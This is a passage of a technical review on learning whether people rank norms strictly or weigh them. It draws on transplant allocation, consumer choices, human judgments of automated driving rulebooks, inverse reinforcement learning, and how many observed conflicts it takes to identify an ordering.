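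The second application used real liver transplant decisions from the United States in 2019. Giving a liver to one patient meant passing over the others, so 3,942 livers and 4,070 patients yielded 2,450,718 observed preferences. The researchers estimated each patient's need from how long the patient would survive without a transplant, and the benefit from how many days the transplant would add to the patient's life.

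The single reward weighted need at 0.0137 per day and benefit at 0.0086, so 104 days of extra benefit could always make up for 65 days of greater need. The ordered model put need at the top, above benefit. According to Hüyük and colleagues, a patient whose need is greater by more than 65 days is then guaranteed the organ, however much more the other patient would benefit.

"Guaranteed" is too strong, because the model is noisy. At a gap of 65 days, its formula gives the patient in greater need only about a 50% chance of being chosen on need alone. The chance is about 71% at 130 days and 98% at a year. The ordering does match the system, which offers livers to the sickest patients first and then lets their doctors decline and wait for a better match. The learned order therefore describes an institution. Even if a doctor personally cared most about benefit, need would still come first in the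 data.

### Recent work on ordered objectives

Hüyük and colleagues learn both the objectives and their order. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, solve a narrower problem, in which the possible orders are known and the learner infers which one applies in each state. The learner computes the best behavior under each order and checks which ones match an expert's behavior. With 10 simulated expert trajectories per problem, the resulting plans reached the goal in 97.2%, 96.4% and 62.8% of trials in three simulated settings. Plans made with the correct assignment of orders to states reached the goal every time.

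*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives lexicographic objectives for MDPs from axioms about preferences, which is more relevant to planning than to inference. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) covers inference with several objectives, but it uses Pareto optimality, which doesn't by itself rank one objective above another.

### Do people choose by strict orders or by weights?

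Psychologists call a weighted sum compensatory, because enough strength on minor points can make up for weakness on a major one. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) contrasts this with take-the-best, where a single feature decides each choice.

Kohli and colleagues compared a strict priority order with a weighted model on the choices of 137 people, who each chose among three tablet computers 15 times. Their method for finding the order estimates a score for each feature, adds random noise to the scores, sorts the features by the result, and keeps the best of 1,000 orders produced this way. The weighted model was a mixed logit, which applies the noisy-choice rule with weights that vary from person to person.

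| Model | Accuracy on the data used for fitting | Accuracy on held-out comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 84.4% | 76.4% |
| Strict order, greedy algorithm | 87.3% | 78.4% |
| Strict order, randomized method | 94.7% | 81.8% |

Strict orders fit the choices of 39% of the participants without error. Kohli and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, on personal computers and smartphones, in which about two thirds of people used lexicographic rules.

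This is good evidence that strict orders predict choices well, but not that people refuse to make trade-offs. The features were all yes/no conditions, such as a price of at most $299, so weights could reproduce any of these strict orders. Weights fitted to each person separately matched the choices used for fitting almost perfectly, but predicted only 76% of held-out comparisons correctly. The strict order may have predicted better because it left less room for overfitting.

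People may also use weights and a strict order together. *Price Competition Under Platform-Mediated Search* (2024) describes an experiment in which people chose between offers of cash and coupons. A utility-maximization model predicted an even split, but 88% took the offer that was better on whichever attribute they considered more important. If the offers were equally attractive overall, these people could have weighed everything first and used the order only to break the tie. Kohli and colleagues say that people use lexicographic rules to break ties, and also when information is hard to retrieve or trade-offs are emotionally difficult. Conflicts between norms may often be emotionally difficult, but none of these experiments involved breaking a norm.

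An observer has to vary the size of the violations to tell the accounts apart. A driver who crosses the line to avoid a delay of 6 but waits through a delay of 3 could have weights of 10 for P, 2 for L and 1.5 for D, or she could have the strict order P, D, L and disregard differences in delay of less than 4. Suppose she now has to go 5 units over the line to pass the obstacle, or wait through a delay of 6. The weighted driver waits, because her weighted total is 10 for crossing and 9 for waiting, while the driver with the strict order still crosses.

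## Learning rulebook priorities for automated driving from human judgments

Helou and colleagues at the self-driving car company Motional built the Reasonable Crowd dataset, which contains people's judgments of cars that break traffic rules in different ways. By contrast, participants in Kohli and colleagues' study chose between tablet computers, and those in Karagulle and colleagues' study mostly compared cars that obeyed the rules.

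The researchers started with 92 traffic scenarios, each of which fixes the road, the other road users and how they move. They made about six versions of each scenario, 576 in total, varying how the car drives. They showed annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, videos of two versions of the same scenario and asked which showed more reasonable driving. The 65 annotators, who had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, made 40,560 judgments of 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

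The researchers also scored every version on 14 rules, which cover collisions, staying on the road and on the correct side of it, clearance from pedestrians and vehicles, yielding, speeding and keeping to the lane. The car broke an average of four rules per version and obeyed all 14 in only about 4% of versions. Most judgments therefore compare one set of violations with another.

The dataset covers two small maps in sunny weather. It has no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users never react to the car. None of the 14 rules concerns delay, so for the driver behind the obstacle, the data could help rank P (clearance) against L (the line), but not D (delay) against either.

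### From votes to labels

Annotators often disagreed, so the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, the noisy-choice rule for pairs, to turn the roughly 24 votes on each pair into one answer. They gave each version the score that made the recorded votes most probable under this rule, and treated the version with the higher score as the better one.

Because the scores draw on all the votes in a scenario, a pair's label can differ from the majority vote on that pair. Suppose 20 annotators judge each pair among three versions. A beats B by 18 votes to 2, B beats C by 18 to 2, and C beats A by 11 to 9. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the model ranks versions by their total votes, here 27 for A, 20 for B and 13 for C. The label therefore puts A above C, although most annotators chose C over A. Using all the votes reduces noise, but it also prevents the labels in a scenario from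 forming a cycle, even if people's preferences do.

The labels also don't record the margin, so a vote of 13 to 11 counts as much as one of 24 to 0. Helou and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately, as the difference between the two vote counts divided by their total, which ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. Agreement was above 0.8 on 763 of the 1,682 pairs, meaning that more than 90% of annotators chose the same version in each of these pairs.

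### An expert rulebook and three learned models

Experts wrote a rulebook for the 14 rules without seeing the data. They put collisions with pedestrians at the top and collisions with vehicles next. To compare two versions, the researchers looked at the most important rule that each one broke. The version that broke the less important of these two rules counted as better, and if both broke the same rule, the one with the smaller violation did. This gave no answer for 118 pairs. In most of those, one version passed too close to a vehicle on the left and the other too close to a vehicle on the right, and the experts had not ranked either rule above the other. The researchers settled these pairs with a small decision tree trained on the labels.

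The researchers compared the rulebook with models trained on the labels alone. Logistic regression is a weighted ordering with the noisy-choice rule and one weight per driving rule. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. It can learn that a rule matters only above some threshold or only in combination with another, but nobody can read a ranking of the rules from it. They tested each model on scenarios left out of its training data.

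| Share of annotators who chose the more popular version | Pairs | Rulebook with decision tree | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% | 54.3% | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.3% | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 70.6% | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 86.8% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| All pairs | 1,682 | 78.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% |

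The rulebook was right on 78.9% of the pairs it could compare by itself. A single decision tree scored 76.4% on all pairs. The median annotator agreed with 84.1% of the labels, but this figure is slightly inflated because the annotators' own votes helped determine the labels.

The rulebook and logistic regression differ by less than a point in overall accuracy, and each result has an error range of two to three points. This difference is too small to show whether people judge driving by priorities or by weights.

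The near-unanimous pairs are more informative. The rulebook got about 100 of them wrong, more than a quarter of all its errors, and disagreement among annotators cannot explain these errors. The random forest made about half as many errors on the same pairs, using the same 14 scores. The scores therefore contained much of the information needed to get these pairs right, but the rulebook's strict comparison didn't use it.

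### A pedestrian collision and a slight drift across the road

In one pair, the car hits a vehicle in one version and a pedestrian in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 judged the version with the vehicle collision more reasonable. The rulebook also ranks that version higher, because hitting a pedestrian is the worst violation on its list, but logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the version with the pedestrian collision higher.

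Helou and colleagues consider the rulebook arguably better than the random forest in this respect, despite its lower accuracy, because its order guarantees that a collision counts as worse than any other kind of violation. Models that learn only from data offer no such guarantee. The researchers could have given collisions more influence in training, but they note that about 14% of pairs already contained a collision.

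The learned weights may have gone wrong because few versions involved hitting a pedestrian. The training method for logistic regression penalizes large weights, so a rule tends to get a small weight when the data contain few violations of it. The severity of the collisions may also have mattered. Collision scores rise with the force of the impact, so a gentle collision with a pedestrian can add less to the weighted sum than a violent one with a car, even if the pedestrian rule has the larger weight.

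The rulebook fails on another pair, in which the car either passes much too close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators chose the version where it strays slightly. The rulebook ranks the two the other way because the experts put staying on the correct side above clearance on the right.

An algorithm that learns strict orders could match this pair by swapping the two rules, but then the car would have to drive any distance on the wrong side to gain even a centimeter of clearance. The annotators would probably reject that too, in which case no strict order of these two rules fits both judgments. Weights can fit both, just as they fit the driver who crosses the line to avoid a delay of 6 but waits through a delay of 3.

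Helou and colleagues instead suggest ignoring violations of the higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data, which resembles Wongpiromsarn's tolerances. Another ranking that fits both the collision pair and the drift pair keeps collisions strictly at the top and allows weighted trade-offs among the lower rules, like the ranked classes of Reyes Castro and colleagues.

### When the rule is wrong and not its priority

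Some of the rulebook's errors came from the rules themselves. In one scenario, the car can change lanes to keep its distance from pedestrians off the road, or it can stay in its lane and break the rule about clearance from them. All 14 annotators preferred staying in the lane. An algorithm that could change only the priorities might infer that people rank lane keeping above clearance from pedestrians. Helou and colleagues concluded instead that the rule required too much clearance, so the annotators saw no violation in staying in the lane.

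Both explanations fit the votes, but they lead to different driving. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the edge of the sidewalk, close enough for the car's mirror to hit them. The car stays in its lane if the algorithm has moved lane keeping above clearance, but moves over if the researchers have only shortened the required distance.

In another scenario, 33 of 34 annotators chose the version that violated the rule about clearance from pedestrians on the road more. The car in the rejected version was going much faster. The rule already requires more room at higher speeds, and the votes suggest that it should require even more. Another pair of versions, with pedestrians on a crosswalk, showed that the rulebook needed a rule about giving way to them there. The data also suggested that it needed comfort rules.

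### Reordering tiers of rules

Helou and colleagues tested priorities that experts had chosen and left fitting a rulebook to future work. In February 2026, the *ScenicRules* team published a method for fitting one with the same labels. Their 19 rules allow more than 10^35 orders, so the team sorts the rules into tiers. Every rule in a higher tier outranks every rule in a lower one, and the order within each tier stays fixed.

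The test on the Reasonable Crowd data used five tiers. The base order starts with safety-critical rules, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules such as keeping clear of pedestrians, social interpretability (being predictable to others) and precautionary measures. The researchers left out progress and passenger comfort because of limitations in the dataset. To fit the order to the labels, their algorithm works as follows:

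1. Count how many labels the current order matches.
2. Swap each pair of tiers in turn, and count again each time.
3. Keep the swap that matches the most labels, if it beats the current order, and repeat until no swap helps.

A more cautious version swaps only neighboring tiers, which preserves more of the experts' order. Another algorithm tunes the rules' thresholds, such as the required clearance. It starts with the highest-priority rule, tries several values for each threshold and keeps the value that matches the most labels.

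| Ranking | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base order | 80.9% ± 1.8 |
| Base order with tuned thresholds | 81.8% ± 2.0 |
| Separate order for each scenario, swapping neighboring tiers | 85.1% |
| Separate order for each scenario, swapping any tiers | 86.0% |
| Separate order for each scenario, exhaustive search | 86.0% |

Without any training, the base order did better than the older rulebook and nearly as well as the random forest. The researchers describe their rulebook as independent of the dataset, but they took some of the rules from Helou and colleagues' paper, which had already reported flaws that the data showed in the original rules. Tuning the thresholds improved the result by less than a point, well within the error range.

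### Testing the gain from separate orders

The researchers regard the rise to 86.0% as confirmation that people's priorities depend on context. The rise would be good evidence of this if they had chosen each scenario's order using some of its pairs and tested it on others, but they report no such test. They tuned the thresholds using Helou and colleagues' division of the data, which keeps all the pairs from a scenario together. That division can't test an order specific to one scenario, because all the pairs from a test scenario are held out, leaving none for choosing its order.

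Other details suggest that the researchers measured accuracy on the same pairs they used to choose the orders. The swapping algorithm uses a single set of labels throughout, and the result for exhaustive search is the best accuracy among all possible orders. Neither method's accuracy has an error range, unlike the results tested on new scenarios. The ScenicRules documentation page *Evaluation against Human Preferences* mentions optimizing on a training split but describes no separate test for these orders.

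Accuracy measured this way cannot fall. With the safety-critical tier fixed at the top, the other four tiers have 24 possible orders, including the base order, so the best of the 24 always matches at least as many labels as the base order does. Over the whole dataset, the base order matches about 1,362 labels and the best orders match 1,446. The gain of 84 pairs across 92 scenarios averages less than one of the roughly 18 pairs in each scenario.

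Luck could account for much of this. Suppose that in one scenario, a different order changes the answer on three pairs, and that all three are toss-ups. The new order gets all three right with probability 1/8, a gain of three pairs over the old order. It gets exactly two right with probability 3/8, a net gain of one. Otherwise the algorithm keeps the old order and gains nothing. The average gain is

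3 × 1/8 + 1 × 3/8 = 0.75 pairs

even though the new order is no better than the old one. The observed gain was about 0.91 pairs per scenario, and the algorithm had 23 alternatives to choose from, not one. Most pairs are not toss-ups, so some of the gain may be real, but the published figures can't show how much. It is also unsurprising that greedy swapping matched exhaustive search when there were only 24 orders to search.

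For a fair test, the researchers would need to hide whole versions of a scenario, not just a few of the 18 pairs. The labels in a scenario come from a single ranking of about six versions, so an algorithm that learns that A beats B and B beats C can already work out that A beats C. Better still, the researchers could learn an order for one type of situation, such as a crowded crossing, and test it on new scenarios of that type. A car on the road would need an order that carries over to new scenarios, because nobody will have labeled the exact situation it is in.

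The 86.0% is more useful as an upper limit. Even when the best order for each scenario is chosen using the answers, 236 labels are still wrong. As long as the safety-critical tier stays at the top, reordering the tiers can fix at most 84 of the base order's 320 errors, or about a quarter. The rest must have other causes, such as badly set thresholds, missing rules, the fixed order within tiers, or trade-offs that depend on the size of the violations. *ScenicRules* attributes much of the gap to differences between annotators. Those differences probably explain part of it, but the older rulebook's errors on near-unanimous pairs suggest that they don't explain all of it.

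### The right choice for the wrong reason

In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The base order puts safety-enhancing rules above social interpretability, so it ranks swerving or changing lanes to restore clearance above holding course. But most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, so the algorithm moved social interpretability above the safety-enhancing rules for this scenario.

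The researchers suggest a better explanation: the annotators didn't hold the loss of clearance against the car because the pedestrians caused it. If so, the new order matches the votes for the wrong reason. Under the same order, the car would also carry on when it was the one closing in on someone standing still. A rule that counts only the clearance lost through the car's own actions would match the votes without changing any priority.

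However, the annotators gave no reasons for their choices, so the explanation based on blame is the researchers' interpretation. People may also have disliked the abrupt maneuver because it looked uncomfortable, and the test left out the comfort rules that would have captured this. Helou and colleagues recommend that future studies ask annotators to comment on each choice, which could help separate these explanations.

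Changing a rule's definition can also change the apparent reason for a choice. *ScenicRules* tested three alternative definitions and recorded how often the rulebook's answer changed and how often a different rule decided the answer.

| Change to the rules | Accuracy | Answers changed | Deciding rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | – | – |
| Add up lost clearance over time instead of taking the worst moment | 80.9% | 6 | 1 |
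| Classify vehicles as front, left or right by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.6% | 23 | 251 |
| Count the car as on the wrong side only if its center is | 79.0% | 69 | 171 |

The change from path to heading matters most in bends. If the road curves left, a vehicle straight ahead of the hood is to the right of the path the car will take. Passing too close to it breaks the front clearance rule if direction is measured from the car's heading, but the right clearance rule if it is measured from the path. Switching definitions changed the deciding rule in 251 pairs, about 15% of the dataset, but changed the answer in only 23. The votes provide little basis for choosing between the definitions, so a conclusion about which kind of clearance people care about would depend largely on how the rules are worded.

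The changed wrong-side rule lets the car stray by up to half its width without a violation. A tolerance like this could fix the error on the pair in which all 14 annotators accepted a slight stray. But accuracy over the whole dataset fell by two points, so half a car's width seems too generous.

### Other judgments and driving logs

A strict order of priorities can match people's judgments well even if the data never test the top priority. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people seven pairs of trajectories from above. Their method ranked the trajectories first by safety (no collisions and no driving on walkways), then by remaining distance to the target, and then by path length. This order matched 124 of 146 votes (84.9%). No fixed ranking could have scored higher, because this one picked the majority's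 choice in all seven pairs.

Ranking distance to the target above safety matched the same 124 votes. The safer trajectory didn't end farther from the target in any of the seven pairs, so the votes can't show which of the two matters more to people. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge this and call for scenarios where safety directly conflicts with progress.

They also report that an equal-weight sum of the three criteria matched only 65.1% of votes, but this isn't evidence against weights in general. They rescaled each criterion within each pair, giving one fixed value to the better trajectory and another to the worse, so two conflicting criteria with equal weights cancel out and produce a tie. With the same rescaling, weights of 4, 2 and 1 would have matched as many votes as the strict order.

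In one of Pohl and colleagues' pairs of trajectories, 7 of 20 people chose the one that hits a cyclist. The researchers think the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified picture. Similarly, Helou and colleagues' videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had occurred. An algorithm that treats such votes as accurate records of preference will underestimate how much people care about collisions.

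Driving logs contain more realistic conflicts between staying in the lane and making progress. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li et al., 2025) studies recordings of trained drivers in a benchmark called NAVSIM. NAVSIM's standard score multiplies penalties for serious violations by a weighted average of other qualities, including progress and lane keeping. In the test recordings, the drivers scored close to 1 on every safety measure but only 0.87 on both progress and lane keeping. The benchmark records a lane violation if the car is more than half a meter from the center of its lane for over two seconds, even if the driver is making room for a stopped vehicle.

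The researchers paired each driver's trajectory with an artificial alternative. In some pairs, the driver left the lane and made more progress than the alternative, and in others, the driver kept to the lane and made less progress. The annotator preferred the driver's trajectory in 608 of the 663 test pairs of these two kinds, or 91.7%. If the preference holds in both kinds of pair, it fits neither a strict priority of lane keeping over progress nor the reverse.

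This result is weaker evidence than it appears. The only annotator was the paper's main author, who discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, and the paper doesn't give separate results for the two kinds of pair. A recorded human trajectory may also be better than an artificial one in ways that neither score measures. Song and colleagues trained a model that uses images and text to judge pairs in context, including pairs that differ only in progress. Its judgments matched the annotator's 76% of the time, but it doesn't produce a ranking of the rules.

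Traffic law settles some conflicts between rules in advance. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses legal priority principles to determine the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about conflicting traffic rules. Thirty drivers answered more than 98% of a sample of the benchmark's questions correctly, though the sample included questions without conflicts. The best of 14 AI models, GPT-5 pro from 2025, got 44% of the conflict questions right. The benchmark tests whether someone can apply the official order of priority, so it can't show which order people would follow on the road.

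Xiong and colleagues used driving logs to learn the exceptions and thresholds in rules, rather than a priority order among them. Their logs contain only successful driving, so a rule that permits everything would fit them perfectly. To avoid learning such rules, the training method gradually tightens each threshold as far as the recorded driving allows and favors rules that require several conditions at once. In a car-following test, removing either the tightening or the preference for multiple conditions made every learned rule trivial. With both in place, the learned acceleration limits came close to those from a user study of comfort. But these limits reflect how hard drivers usually accelerate, and drivers might accept harder acceleration if they had a reason to.

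The exceptions the system learned also depended on which conflicts the logs contained. It almost always learned the exception for overtaking, but in scenario types with little overtaking, such as following another car, it sometimes learned the speed limit with no exception.

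## How many conflicts it takes to determine an ordering

If a driver crosses the line at the same obstacle a thousand times without exception, an observer learns no more about her weights than from the first crossing. More conflicts help only if they differ from the earlier ones in a way that bears on the weights. The number of conflicts an observer needs therefore depends first on what the observer could learn from unlimited conflicts.

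### Weights from choices without mistakes

Suppose the driver always picks her best option. She crosses the line to avoid a delay of 6, but waits if the delay is 3. Her crossing shows that 3·w(L) ≤ 6·w(D) and that 3·w(L) ≤ w(P). Her waiting shows that 3·w(D) ≤ 3·w(L). Together,

w(D) ≤ w(L) ≤ 2·w(D) and w(P) ≥ 3·w(L)

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any choices, so the weights consistent with the observed choices form a cone with its tip at zero. Observing a new conflict can rule out part of the cone, but a finite number of observed choices never narrows it to a single line. The choices therefore determine neither the scale of the weights nor their exact ratios.

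The driver's choices so far set no upper limit on the weight of P, because she has never given up clearance. An observer can find a limit only by seeing a conflict in which she does. With weights of 10, 2 and 1.5, she would squeeze past next to a crash barrier if the delay were longer than about 6.7. If she never meets a delay that long, her choices fit both a driver who would give up clearance to avoid a long enough delay and one who never would.

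### Weights from noisy choices

In the earlier example of 1,000 trips past one obstacle, the driver's occasional mistakes gave two equations:

6·w(D) − 3·w(L) = 3

w(P) − 3·w(L) = 4

With three unknown weights, one number, t, stays free. For any t of zero or more, the weights 4 + 3t for P, t for L and 0.5 + 0.5t for D fit perfectly. Raising t by 1 adds 3 to the penalty for each of the driver's options (squeezing past, crossing and waiting), so it never affects her choice, and more trips past the same obstacle cannot reveal t.

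A different obstacle can. If the delay is 3, she waits about 4.5 times as often as she crosses, which gives a third equation:

3·w(L) − 3·w(D) = ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5

The only solution is now 10, 2 and 1.5. In general, an observer needs one independent equation per norm, and a choice among m options gives at most m − 1. With 14 norms and three options per choice, the observer needs at least seven different situations, each repeated often enough to measure how often each option is chosen.

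Even then, the solution assumes a known level of noise, because choices alone cannot separate the noise from the size of the weights.

When the driver makes a series of choices, hidden tolls can take many more forms. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that the noisy-choice model in inverse reinforcement learning is the same as one that economists use for repeated decisions. His equations can be rearranged to give the reward for taking action a in state s:

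r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · expected V(next state)

Here π is the observed policy, V(s) is the value of being in state s, and γ is the discount factor. Unlimited data reveals π but not V, and any V gives a reward that fits the behavior perfectly, which leaves one free number for every state. Raising V for a state lowers the driver's reward for entering it and raises her reward for leaving it, and the two changes cancel after discounting. This is called potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the only other ambiguity in this model concerns events that never occur. Assuming perfect choices doesn't remove the problem. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes three standard models of behavior, one of them strictly optimal, and under each of them a policy fits a whole set of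 rewards.

Norm weights are easier to identify than arbitrary rewards because 14 norms have only 14 weights, regardless of the number of states, and most tolls don't correspond to any combination of norms. The ambiguity remains only where some combination of norms acts as a toll, as 3, 1 and 0.5 do at the obstacle.

Changing the situation also helps when the observed behavior is a series of choices. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two experts who have the same reward but act in different environments. With |S| states, there are 2|S| unknown values of V, one per state in each environment. The observer can recover the reward up to an added constant if and only if the equations linking these values have rank 2|S| − 1, which leaves one number free. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)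 cites a proof that if the environments differ enough, the learned reward will carry over to new ones even though part of it is still unknown.

The leftover constant can change behavior. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every step's reward leaves behavior unchanged only if the number of steps is fixed or otherwise controlled. For the driver, a constant penalty per step would act as a norm against delay, because waiting takes more steps.

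### Conflicts that separate weights from a strict order

The driver crosses when the delay is 6 but waits when it is 3. This is consistent with both weights and a strict order with a tolerance. A better test sets one norm against two others. Suppose her weights are 10, 2 and 1.5, and she faces three choices.

| Alternative to squeezing past | Cost of squeezing past | Cost of the alternative | What she does |
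|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the line by 3 | 10 | 6 | Crosses |
| Wait through a delay of 4 | 10 | 6 | Waits |
| Cross by 3 and be delayed by 4 | 10 | 12 | Squeezes past |

The first two choices show that the driver prioritizes avoiding a clearance violation of 1 over avoiding either a line violation of 3 or a delay of 4. Under a strict order, avoiding the clearance violation must also take priority over avoiding the other two together, so the driver would never squeeze past. A fixed tolerance doesn't change this, because the violations are the same size each time.

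Linguists call this a gang effect. In Optimality Theory, a grammar strictly ranks the constraints that a word or phrase may violate, and selects the best form by lexicographic comparison. Harmonic Grammar weights the constraints instead. Bane, Riggle and Sonderegger (2008) note in *The VC Dimension of Constraint-Based Grammars* that gang effects let Harmonic Grammar generate languages that ranked constraints cannot.

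If every norm is simply kept or broken, gang effects are the only evidence that can distinguish a weighted model from a strict order. Conflicts between two single norms cannot do this, because weights of 4, 3 and 2 for P, L and D predict the same choices as the strict order P, L, D. The models differ only when the driver has to choose between breaking P, which has a weight of 4, and breaking both L and D, which have a combined weight of 5.

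No finite record can rule out weights in favor of a strict order, because if a strict order fits the record, sufficiently unequal weights fit it too. For example, if the driver accepts a delay of 1,000 to avoid crossing the line by 0.1, the observer can conclude only that w(L) is at least 10,000 times w(D). Hüyük and colleagues point out that no single reward function of any form can represent a strict order over two real-valued scores, but their result applies to all possible pairs of scores, and a finite record contains only some of them.

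### Rankings that weighted STL can express

Some rankings cannot be recovered because no weights in the model produce them. Karagulle and colleagues (2026) ask whether the weights of a formula in weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL) can put a given set of trajectories in every possible order. Their first example has two conditions joined by "and", called P and L here, and four trajectories that satisfy both.

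| Trajectory | Robustness under P | Robustness under L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 8 |

A trajectory's score is the smaller of w(P) times its first number and w(L) times its second. If w(P) is tiny compared with w(L), the first number determines every score and the ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4. As w(P) grows, trajectories swap places until the ranking is 4, 3, 2, 1. Each pair swaps only once, and four trajectories form six pairs, so at most seven of the 24 possible rankings can occur.

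Karagulle and colleagues list seven rankings for this example, but two of those are impossible and one possible ranking is missing. With these numbers, trajectories 1 and 4 swap places when the weights are equal, and so do trajectories 2 and 3, which leaves six rankings. Changing trajectory 4's robustness under P from 0.125 to 0.1 separates the two swaps and gives seven.

The limit comes from having only one free ratio. A weighted sum of two norms has the same limit, because each pair of trajectories swaps order at most once as the ratio varies. In WSTL, however, rewriting a formula can add weights without changing its logical meaning. "(P and L) or (P and L)" is logically equivalent to "P and L", but its score is the larger of two separately weighted minimums. A different weight can then control each trajectory's score, so all 24 rankings become possible. The extra weights in "(P and L)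 and (P and L)" allow no new rankings, because a minimum of minimums is still a minimum.

Whether repeating a formula helps depends on its structure. For "A or B", the largest set of trajectories that Karagulle and colleagues could confirm the weights can rank in every order had two members. Joining two copies of the formula with "or" left the size at two, and joining them with "and" raised it to four. These figures are lower bounds because the test can miss sets that work.

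If no weights reproduce a person's choices, the choices may still be consistent, and the problem may be how the formula is written. Repeating part of a formula also makes the weights harder to interpret. In "(P and L) or (P and L)", swapping the weights of the two copies leaves every score unchanged, so no amount of data can show which copy has which weights.

### Counting strict orders

There are n! strict orders over n norms. Each yes/no answer at best halves the number that remain, so k answers can distinguish at most 2^k orders. The observer therefore needs at least log₂(n!) answers in the worst case.

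| Norms | Strict orders | Minimum number of yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 14 (the Reasonable Crowd rules) | 87 billion | 37 |
| 15 (nuTonomy's production code) | 1.3 trillion | 41 |
| 200 (estimate for a whole city) | about 10^375 | 1,246 |

These numbers are small because each answer can eliminate many orders. An observer who only watches may need far more conflicts, since many choices will repeat what earlier ones showed.

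### Every neighboring pair has to be tested

Whether a record of choices identifies the driver's order of norms depends on the pairs of norms that are next to each other in that order. Suppose someone swaps two neighboring norms, such as the fourth and fifth. The new order predicts a different choice between two options only if the options tie on the first three norms and the fourth and fifth favor different options. Such a choice is decisive for that pair. If the record contains no decisive choice for the pair, both orders fit the whole record, and the observer cannot tell which one the driver has.

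A record that identifies the order must therefore contain a decisive choice for each of the n − 1 neighboring pairs. If the driver makes no mistakes, these choices are also enough, because the observer can work out the order from the bottom up. The decisive choice for the two lowest norms involves no others, so it settles their order. In the decisive choice for the next pair up, the lowest norm may also favor the option she chose. But the observer already knows that this norm ranks below the one favoring the other option, so only the higher norm of the pair can explain the choice. The same argument applies to each pair above.

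A choice between two options is decisive for at most one neighboring pair of rules, because the higher rule in the pair must be the first on which the options differ. An order of 14 rules has 13 neighboring pairs, so identifying it takes at least 13 such choices. If the driver's order is P, D, L, her choice to cross instead of waiting is decisive for D and L. Her choice to cross instead of squeezing past involves a conflict between P and L, which are not neighbors, so a single crossing does not determine the order of P and D.

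The minimums of 13 and 37 are consistent because checking that a list is in order takes fewer comparisons than sorting it. Someone checking a list already knows which items are neighbors. Thirteen well-chosen conflicts can confirm an order that the observer suspects, but an observer who starts with no idea of the order cannot count on finding those 13 first.

A demonstration can reveal more about an ordering than a pairwise judgment, because the person rejects every other option. Riggle (2009), in *The Complexity of Ranking Hypotheses in Optimality Theory*, gives an example with five syllable constraints. For some inputs, the form a speaker chooses alone identifies the speaker's language. But the 120 rankings of these constraints produce only 12 languages. Even someone who heard every sentence of a language could not always tell which ranking the speaker had, because some conflicts between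 the constraints never affect the result.

### Partial orders

Rulebooks can order norms in many more ways than strict orders can, because two norms may also be equal or incomparable. Three norms have 29 possible preorders, compared with six strict orders. Fourteen norms have about 1.2 × 10^23 preorders, so even in theory an observer needs at least 77 yes/no answers to identify one, compared with 37 for a strict order.

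Testing only neighboring pairs also fails. If none of the 14 rules outranks another, ranking any single pair produces a valid rulebook that differs only in that pair, so the observer has to test all 91 pairs. Real rulebooks are much closer to strict orders. The experts' rulebook for the Reasonable Crowd data, which Helou and colleagues tested, leaves only four pairs incomparable.

Since a single forced choice cannot reveal such a gap, the observer has to repeat the conflict or let the person answer "neither".

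### Predicting choices without knowing the whole order

An observer who only wants to predict most of the driver's choices doesn't need the exact order. Suppose an order mispredicts more than a fraction ε of the conflicts she meets. The probability that it fits m randomly drawn conflicts is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are n! orders, so the probability that any order with this error rate fits all m conflicts is less than n! · e^(−εm). For 14 norms and an error rate of 10%, this falls below 5% after 282 conflicts. Any order that fits all 282 will then probably predict at least 90% of her choices.

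This method doesn't work for weights, because there are infinitely many sets of them. Learning theory uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead. For strict orders, it is the size of the largest set of conflicts for which every combination of answers fits some order. With three norms, the conflicts P against L and L against D have four combinations of answers, and each fits an order. Adding P against D makes a cycle possible, and no order fits a cycle. More generally, *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (2010) uses the fact that among n items, no set of n pairs allows every combination of answers. Riggle proves that the VC dimension for n constraints is n − 1 even when options violate several constraints at once.

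Bane and colleagues prove that weights have the same VC dimension, although they can produce patterns that strict orders cannot. They conclude that learning difficulty is no reason to prefer one model over the other. A standard formula that Riggle quotes then gives a bound for both:

m = (4/ε) · ( d · ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ) )

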